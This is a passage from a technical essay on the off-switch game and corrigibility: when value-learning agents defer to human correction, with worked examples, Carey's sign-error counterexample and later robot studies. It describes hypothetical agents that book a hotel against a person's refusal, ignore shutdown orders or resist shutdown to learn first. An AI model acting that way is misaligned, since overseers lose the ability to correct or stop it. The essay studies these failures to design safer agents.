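| −10 to 90 | 0.1 | 5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 90 | 0 | None | 45 | 0 |

Now suppose asking lowers utility by 1 because it interrupts Alice. The first Rob still asks, but the second books without asking. The second Rob excluded nothing in its range and assigns a probability of 0.1 to Alice disliking the hotel, yet it behaves just like the third, which assigns zero probability to harm.

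The size of the probability therefore matters, as well as whether it is positive. In the earlier example, the room assistant could discover a dislike of quiet after about 24 choices, starting from a prior with 1 per cent spread evenly over θ from −2 to 0 and 99 per cent over 0 to 2. With the same prior and two equally priced rooms that differ by one unit of quiet, asking is worth only 0.01 units of price. If asking cost more than that, the assistant would book the quieter room without asking. With an even spread from −2 to 2, asking would be worth 0.5 units.

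A designer could make the agent ask more often by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's utility. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, especially when it had more actions to choose from. For high-stakes actions, a designer can avoid this loss by keeping the prior accurate and either making it easier for the agent to ask or requiring it to get permission.

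### When the person may answer wrongly

The theorem also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, analyse the game for any belief about U and any probability of human error. The comparison is simple if the person gives the wrong answer with the same probability ε whether the action is good or bad. Let L be the probability of harm multiplied by the average harm, and G the probability of benefit multiplied by the average benefit. Compared with acting at once, asking saves (1 − ε)L by stopping harmful actions and loses εG by stopping good ones. An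 agent that would otherwise act should therefore ask only if

ε < L / (L + G).

The first Rob has an L of 8 and a G of 18, so it should ask as long as Alice answers wrongly less than 31 per cent of the time. The second has an L of 0.5 and a G of 40.5, so the limit is only 1.2 per cent, which agrees with Neth's calculation. Neth points out that a similar failure can happen at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough. Full support cannot prevent this, since it puts no lower limit on L.

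Errors also matter more when the agent is overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U has no reason to wait for a person who might choose wrongly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion for a robot that learns utility from a person's stated preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that used only its most probable utility function never deferred, while robots that kept an approximate posterior sometimes did. This is a good reason to keep the whole posterior, but the simulated robots used the same family of priors that generated the people's utilities. Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of a different prior to future work.

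### Listening without deferring

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. If Rob is such an agent, letting Alice's answer inform its decision will not lower its expected utility, provided the answer is free. Neth shows that this does not guarantee deference, because to defer, Rob must also follow the answer.

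Suppose Alice answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, and she tells the second Rob that she doesn't want the hotel. Rob now thinks there is an 84 per cent chance that she would dislike it. But under its prior, the average loss is only 5 if she dislikes the hotel and the average gain is 45 if she likes it, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob therefore books the hotel despite her refusal. Always following her answer would be worth 39.7 on average, slightly less than the 40 from always booking.

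Neth's other objection is that some agents may not value information. Good's theorem fails for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, because they may turn down free evidence to avoid the risk of being misled. It can also fail for agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, or that doubt they will update correctly. If the second Rob thought there was a 2 per cent chance that it would update incorrectly and do the opposite of what Alice wanted, it would again prefer to book without asking.

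One reply is that an agent should sometimes overrule an unreliable person, as a self-driving car should overrule a toddler. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the agent has a sensible prior. But the off-switch argument was supposed to show how people could be kept safe when designers cannot specify utility correctly, and specifying the prior may be just as hard. This objection is convincing because in the example Rob's refusal to defer depends entirely on how much harm its prior allows for.

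### A sign error outside the prior

Carey gives a counterexample in which a value learner ignores an order to shut down even though its prior has full support over its parameter. The parameter θ is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or enter another state, where it can continue or shut down. Shutting down is worth 0.

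| θ | Prior probability | True payoff from continuing | Faulty agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −50 | 54 |

The true payoff is 2 − 52θ, but the faulty agent uses 2 + 52θ. Whatever it learns about θ, it expects continuing to be worth at least 2, so it never has a reason to shut down. The error and θ = 1 occur together in 5 per cent of games. These games contribute −2.5 to the person's average payoff over all games, and the other games cannot make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

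The faulty agent's prior gives positive probability to both values of θ, one of which is correct. But in its model neither value gives a payoff of −50, so the agent assigns zero probability to harm, and the off-switch theorem does not guarantee a strict gain from obeying. Full support over the parameter does not help here, as with the heating assistant's straight lines.

The designer could instead give the agent some probability w that the reward function has the other sign, which in this case is the correct one. Carey's agent assumes that the person gives the best order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an order at random. With ε = 0.01 and only two possible orders, to continue or to shut down, the person gives the wrong one 0.5 per cent of the time. After an order to shut down, the agent should obey if the expected payoff from continuing is negative:

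w × (0.995 × (−50) + 0.005 × 2) + (1 − w) × (0.005 × 2 + 0.005 × 54) < 0.

The agent obeys if w is above 0.56 per cent. If the person instead gives the wrong order 1 per cent of the time, w must be above 1.1 per cent. With w at 1 per cent, the agent would therefore obey in the first case and disobey in the second.

These figures are based only on the order to shut down. Suppose the person had earlier ordered the agent to take the safe option as well, and that mistakes in the two orders are independent. With a 0.5 per cent error rate, the agent would shut down if w were above about 0.003 per cent. A small probability on the correct sign can therefore make a large difference, but only if the designer suspects that the sign may be wrong.

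### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with a good prior has less reason to defer as it learns. Suppose the room assistant is choosing between two equally priced rooms that differ by one unit of quiet, and its posterior for θ is normal with mean 1.

| Posterior standard deviation | Probability that the quieter room is worse | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 per cent | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 per cent | 0.0042 |
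| 0.25 | 0.003 per cent | 0.0000018 |

Every posterior in the table has full support, but even a tiny penalty for asking would stop the last assistant from consulting the guest. This is harmless if the posterior is converging on the truth, but if the assistant is wrong, it becomes less willing to accept correction as it grows more confident.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem of *fully updated deference* with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. This suggests that people don't want blue paperclips, so the AI has two theories left.

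Suppose making the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A guess between the remaining theories is then worth 0.5. If the AI expects people to achieve 0.6 on their own after switching it off, it should accept shutdown rather than guess. But the AI could also resist shutdown, find out which product people want, and then make it. If finding out reduces the value by 0.1, this plan is worth 0.9, which is more than accepting shutdown. Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to let them switch it off.

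The original game leaves out the possibility of a robot with other sources of information disabling its off switch, learning what it needs and then deciding whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

In the standard version of the problem, people want none of the AI's three products. Their true utility function has probability zero in the AI's prior, so the plan that the AI values at 0.9 may be worthless or disastrous for them. In a 2022 discussion with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Russell replied that this is a fault in the prior. If the prior included the true utility function and the AI learned it, the AI could be right that switching it off would leave people worse off. Russell added that a small error in the prior need not be serious, because if the AI maximised a utility function only 0.1 per cent different from the true one, people would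 still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility available to them.

As with the omitted attributes earlier, the second part of this reply holds only if the two functions also nearly agree about the unfamiliar outcomes the AI might bring about.

Russell's main point also has an answer. People want an off switch in case the learning goes wrong. If the AI accepts shutdown only when its prior and choice model are good enough to lead it to the truth, the switch may fail in exactly the cases where people need it. A more capable AI will make fewer mistakes about facts, but it will still use its prior and choice model to decide what counts as a mistake about values, so greater ability does not correct errors in either.

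Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that any learning rule anyone can now state would leave the AI far from human values even after it had learned all it could. The exchange contains no proof of this. He also argued that the AI would stop deferring once it was convinced that further evidence wasn't worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. It could foresee this point and protect itself from shutdown beforehand. Russell replied that if observing people for longer might itself do harm, the AI would have a reason to ask permission to keep observing. This is right, but again only if the AI assigns enough probability to the harm.

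Full support removes the standard example because, if the space contains the true utility function, the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. The wider problem remains, since a wrong choice model can still lead the agent away from that function. Uncertainty is most useful as a safeguard while the agent still has a lot to learn and people can still improve its prior, and a designer should not rely on it after that.

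### When the assistant knows something the person does not

The original game assumes the person knows U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when each side has information the other lacks. In their main example, an assistant has some code that might delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

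| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Under the best plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person, who knows this plan, again allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

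The assistant does better by not always asking, even though the person is rational, every combination has positive probability, and running either kind of code might help or harm. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. If the person knows only part of this, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is to run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff is 1 in the first case and 4/3 in the second, where always asking would give 7/6.

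Less deference is better for the person in these examples because the payoffs are correct. If the assistant had misjudged what legacy code could do, its best plan would remove the person's chance to stop it. Communication can help. In the first example, if the assistant can tell the person which code it has, always waiting gives a payoff of 2, because the person can then allow exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs. But Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send more messages can reduce deference if it still cannot send everything it knows.

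### Rewarding deference directly

Some designers would rather not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Carey considers giving the agent a large reward for shutting down, but an agent with the correct reward function then shuts down too and does nothing useful. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate utility functions, with weights that decrease in this order:

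1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The first function gives 1 for waiting and −1 for either acting without permission or switching off uninvited, so the agent has no incentive to shut itself down. The task utility must stay between −B and B for a known B. If the five weights are α₁ to α₅, the agent gets 2α₁ more from the first function by waiting than by doing either of the other two. In the proof, the most it can lose through truthfulness, caution and the task is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The designer therefore makes α₁ larger than α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, so that waiting always has the higher total utility.

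This inequality does not involve the prior over what the person wants. With suitable weights, an agent with Carey's sign error would still wait at the point where it could continue or shut down, because the 54 it wrongly expects could not outweigh the reward for waiting. The proposal also covers the file-deletion game, where the assistant always waits and can truthfully tell the person which code it has.

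The method replaces assumptions about the prior with assumptions about the other utility functions. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a single round stays small if the learned total utility is close to the intended one in every possible case and the agent plans nearly optimally. A sign error in the function that rewards waiting would violate the first condition. The result that the person benefits on average also assumes that they press the switch whenever they expect the action to do more harm than good, because even an agent that always waits can't protect a person who approves the wrong action.

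An agent that waits before every action can also be tiresome. The room assistant would have to ask about every booking, even when the guest's answer is obvious. A designer could require waiting only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and let the agent use its posterior to decide whether to wait before the others. The designer would then have to specify which actions require waiting.

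## Testing in use whether the true utility function was left out

The guest's recorded choices show a sign that the designer excluded negative values of θ, though the room assistant's narrow posterior does not. The guest takes the quieter of two equally priced rooms 27 per cent of the time, while every permitted candidate predicts at least 50 per cent. The designer can test for the exclusion by checking for such a gap.

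### Comparing predictions with choices

A *predictive check* asks whether even the best permitted candidate could plausibly have produced the record:

1. Before looking at the record, choose a quantity to compare, such as the number of times the guest took the quieter room.
2. Find the permitted candidate whose prediction comes closest to the observed number. Here it is θ = 0.
3. Calculate how often that candidate would produce a gap at least as large.
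4. If the answer is below a threshold fixed beforehand, conclude that something in the model is wrong.

Another test compares the model's fit with that of a deliberately broad rival model, which only has to predict choices, not describe what the guest wants. A simple rival treats the probability that the guest takes the quieter room as unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the guest takes the quieter room k times in n choices, this rival gives the exact sequence a probability of 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The candidate θ = 0 gives the same sequence a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The test divides the rival's probability by the candidate's.

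The table shows both tests on the most likely record of each length (own arithmetic, like all the figures for the room example below).

| Choices | Quieter room taken | Chance of so few if θ = 0 | Rival's fit divided by that of θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 2.1 per cent | 3.2 |
| 50 | 13 | 0.05 per cent | 62 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.0002 per cent | 6,500 |

The evidence is weak after twenty choices but strong after fifty. The last column also overstates how well the designer's prior fits, because that prior covers the whole range from 0 to 2 and so fits worse than its best single member.

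A rival model must be able to represent the way the guest's choices depart from the designer's model. Suppose a guest likes medium quiet best and values both a noisy room and a silent one at one unit less. This guest takes the quieter room 73 per cent of the time when offered noisy or medium, and 27 per cent of the time when offered medium or silent. If the record holds 50 choices of each kind, the guest takes the quieter room about half the time overall, just as θ = 0 predicts. The rival with one unknown frequency then fits about eight times worse than θ = 0, while a rival with a separate frequency for each kind of choice fits about 3,900 times better. The designer should therefore split the record by price, quiet score and type of trip before trusting a good overall match.

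### False alarms

The predictive check will sometimes raise a false alarm by chance. Among 10,000 guests who are indifferent to quiet, about 207 will take the quieter room five times or fewer in their first 20 choices. If the assistant repeats the check after every choice, with the same threshold each time, an indifferent guest will eventually set it off.

The comparison with a rival is more reliable under repeated checking. If the guest's true θ is in the permitted range and the choice model is right, the chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The rival's probability for the record, divided by the true candidate's, is never negative and behaves like a fair bet, with an expected value of 1 at every length, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Using the best candidate instead of the true one can only lower the ratio, because the best candidate fits at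 least as well. The noise-loving guest's ratio would pass 20 after about 45 typical choices.

Both tests can give false alarms if the choice model is wrong. Suppose an indifferent guest makes five bookings on each of four trips and repeats the first choice of each trip. The 20 choices then contain only four independent ones, and the chance of five or fewer quieter rooms rises from 2 to 31 per cent. The one-unit bias towards the first room listed, described earlier, can have the same effect. If the website lists the noisier room first 80 per cent of the time, a guest with this bias and θ = 0.2, well inside the designer's range, takes the quieter room 40 per cent of the time, and the ratio passes 20 after about 300 choices. An alarm therefore indicates that the combination of candidates and choice model is wrong, but not which of the two to change.

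### Robots that check their own features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of this kind. It simulates a person who gives orders and a robot that may disobey. The robot uses the orders so far to estimate how much weight the person gives each feature on a list, then takes the action that looks best. If the person sometimes errs and the list has the right features, this robot eventually produces more utility for the person than one that always obeys. When features were missing, it could produce less, and it disobeyed more than it should. When the list had irrelevant extra features, it obeyed more and still produced more utility than the robot that always obeys. This is a practical argument for a broad set of candidate utility functions.

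The test relies on a property of maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable. A robot using this method will follow its first order as long as some weights make that order the best action. An order that no weights could justify is a sign of a missing feature. If three rooms at the same price have quiet scores of 0, 1 and 2, no value of θ makes the middle one strictly best, so a guest who asks for it must care about something else or have made a mistake.

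The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it fits weights to that order alone and records whether it would have obeyed. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below one, it stays obedient. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

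The test works when the known features are few compared with the available actions, but it can miss a missing feature when the two numbers are close. Milli and colleagues' simulations used ten actions and ten features. A robot that lacked just one of those features would always pass, provided it allowed large enough weights. This is because ten randomly placed points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they span, and for every corner some set of weights makes it the best. Carey warns more broadly that a system that handles only some kinds of misspecification will remain incorrigible with respect to the others.

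Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied the problem on a real robot arm with seven joints. Their robot keeps a joint distribution over the feature weights θ and the person's reliability β, rather than fixing β in advance. θ is held to length one to set the scale. If the most probable β is low for every θ, no candidate explains the person's behavior well, and the robot can flag this.

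Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a feature, the robot spread its belief over all the weights at the lowest values of β. But a known feature that correlates with the missing one can hide the omission: from another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently learned to avoid laptops.

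Physical corrections arrive while the robot is moving, so the full calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate confidence from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight people give to their own effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and the estimate is high. Someone turning the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but pushes much harder than that requires, so the estimate is low.

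Corrections from another 12 people, each labelled by whether the robot knew the relevant feature, showed how β̂ is distributed in each case. From this the robot calculates the probability w that its features explain a new correction, and updates by

new θ = old θ − α × w × (change in the known features),

where α sets the speed of learning and θ weights costs, so a feature that the person pushed upwards becomes cheaper. An ordinary learner sets w to 1.

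In the final study, 12 participants corrected the arm with both kinds of learner. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand so that they all taught the same objective. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence ended significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated its confidence, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted did not differ significantly.

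That last result fits the method, which stops a correction about the angle from corrupting the weight on height but doesn't teach the robot about angles. Discounting is also risky, because a correction the robot can't explain may be the one that matters most. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with a person could stop and ask, and that one receiving occasional corrections could dismiss those it can't explain and carry on. Stopping to ask is much safer for a value learner.

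Low confidence is also a less specific sign of a missing utility function than a failed prediction. When the rooms are equally priced and θ is confined to positive values, a noise-loving guest and a guest who picks at random both push β towards zero. Only the noise-loving guest fails the predictive check, because that guest chooses the quieter room 27 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give about 50 per cent.

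### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly used these flags to prompt questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods in which a robot flags human input that its candidates cannot explain, and uses its own diagnosis to choose which pairs of behaviours to ask the person to compare.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that the demonstrations failed to teach. A feature that people control carefully varies little from one demonstration to the next, so a large spread means people either didn't care about the feature or weren't attending to it. The robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations with it in mind. Among 12 participants, this raised the learned reward by about 2 per cent of its range, whereas asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by about the same amount.

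The method assumes that the designer has already listed the features, so it can find neglected features on that list but can't find any that are missing from it. It can also introduce an omission. In the simulations with extra objects on the table, a language model first removed the features it classified as irrelevant, and the robot never asked about them.

Assistance-game research has tended to set the problem aside. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* excludes human actions that are very unlikely under every candidate goal, and notes that a robot seeing one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Doing nothing is reasonable when an action fits no candidate, but a person with an unlisted goal may act in ways that do fit one. In the paper's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At the decisive step, the person can place a block at the side or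 on top, and each placement makes a perfectly rational robot certain of one shape. If the person were building a third shape that also needs a block at the side, the robot would become just as certain of the wrong shape and would have no reason to stop.

### Adding what was missing

After an alarm, someone has to work out which candidate to add, and words often reveal this faster than choices do. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features in response to spoken corrections. If a user says not to spill coffee on the laptop, a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it. It may then widen the feature from laptops to all electronics and delete features that now seem irrelevant. Afterwards, the robot learns the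 feature weights from demonstrations.

In the grid-world tests, an earlier method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 where one feature was missing, but 0.59 where an existing feature needed widening. FLEX can also delete features, which is riskier than adding them. Deleting a feature sets its weight to zero with certainty, so a language model repeats the room designer's original mistake based on one remark. A spike-and-slab prior could make the feature improbable while still allowing for the user to care about it later.

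FLEX assumes a uniform prior over the user's true feature set and has the language model propose a single answer, so it doesn't need to assign the new feature a probability. A Bayesian learner does, and Bayes' rule can't determine what that probability should be.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called *reverse Bayesianism*, for updating probabilities when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same, so if the new candidate receives probability w, every old candidate keeps 1 − w times its former probability. The rule doesn't specify w, but a designer could base it on experience. If 3 of 200 earlier guests turned out to have tastes outside the model, a total of 1.5 per cent for all such tastes would be a sensible start.

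The designer should apply the rule to the prior and then reprocess the record, because a new attribute can change the meaning of old choices. Suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the guest has taken the quieter room four times out of four. The odds in favour of θ = 1 are then 4.6 to one. The designer then notices that each of those rooms also had the better view, and adds a weight on views that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Reprocessing the four choices lowers the odds to 2.5 to one, because a liking for views explains some of the record. Applying the rule to the posterior instead would have left the odds at 4.6 to one.

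### Using the same choices twice

The designer can legitimately process the record again only if w does not already reflect it. For example, if θ = −1 has a prior share of 1 per cent and θ = 0 has 99 per cent, one pass through the record of 100 choices, 27 of them for quieter rooms, gives odds of about 600 to one for θ = −1. If the designer uses that result as the new prior and processes the same record again, the odds become 35 million to one, although the guest has made no new choices.

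Searching the record for a candidate that fits is a less obvious form of double use. Suppose a guest chooses at random and a designer tries 1,000 irrelevant attributes, each of which favours one room of every pair by chance. Each attribute has a 0.6 per cent chance of agreeing with at least 16 of 20 choices, so about six of them will, and the best will look like a discovery. One remedy is to divide w among everything the designer tried. This lowers each attribute's log prior by a further ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whereas agreement with 16 of 20 choices adds at most 3.9 nats.

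Testing the new candidate on fresh choices is cleaner but slow. A guest who books ten rooms a year would take five years to make fifty more choices, so asking the guest directly is usually better.

The designer can avoid much of this by including the broad rival in the prior from the start. With a prior share of 1 per cent, the rival would overtake θ = 0 between the 50th and the 100th choice by ordinary updating, and the odds in its favour would reach 66 to one at the 100th. The assistant can use a rival that only predicts frequencies to decide when to stop trusting the other candidates and ask, but not to decide which room to book. It can use a rival made of utility functions, like the broad component of a mixture, for both decisions.

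### Omissions that leave no trace

All these tests need choices that the omission affects. Suppose the guest hates shared bathrooms, the model has no weight for them, and every room so far has had a private one. Adding the missing weight would not change the probability of any recorded choice, so, as with quiet and height, more choices of the same kind would not help to detect the omission. A missing weight is nearly as hard to detect when the attribute is rare. If a model gives each of two rooms a probability of one half, one choice between them can favour a rival model by a factor of at most 2, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes at least five choices in which the bathrooms differ.

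The same limit applies to robots. Merker and colleagues point out that when a feature stays constant or rarely appears in training, demonstrators cannot show the robot how to handle it. Bobu and colleagues call for more varied human input, since a wrong candidate utility function is less likely to fit all of it. But people can vary only the situations they can arrange safely, which may not include those where omitting the true utility function would do the most harm.

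The remaining precaution is for the assistant to list the attributes that have never varied in past bookings and ask the user before the first booking that changes one, however well its model has predicted so far. This would catch the shared bathroom only if the hotel's description of the room mentions bathrooms; otherwise, the assistant would see an ordinary room at a good price.
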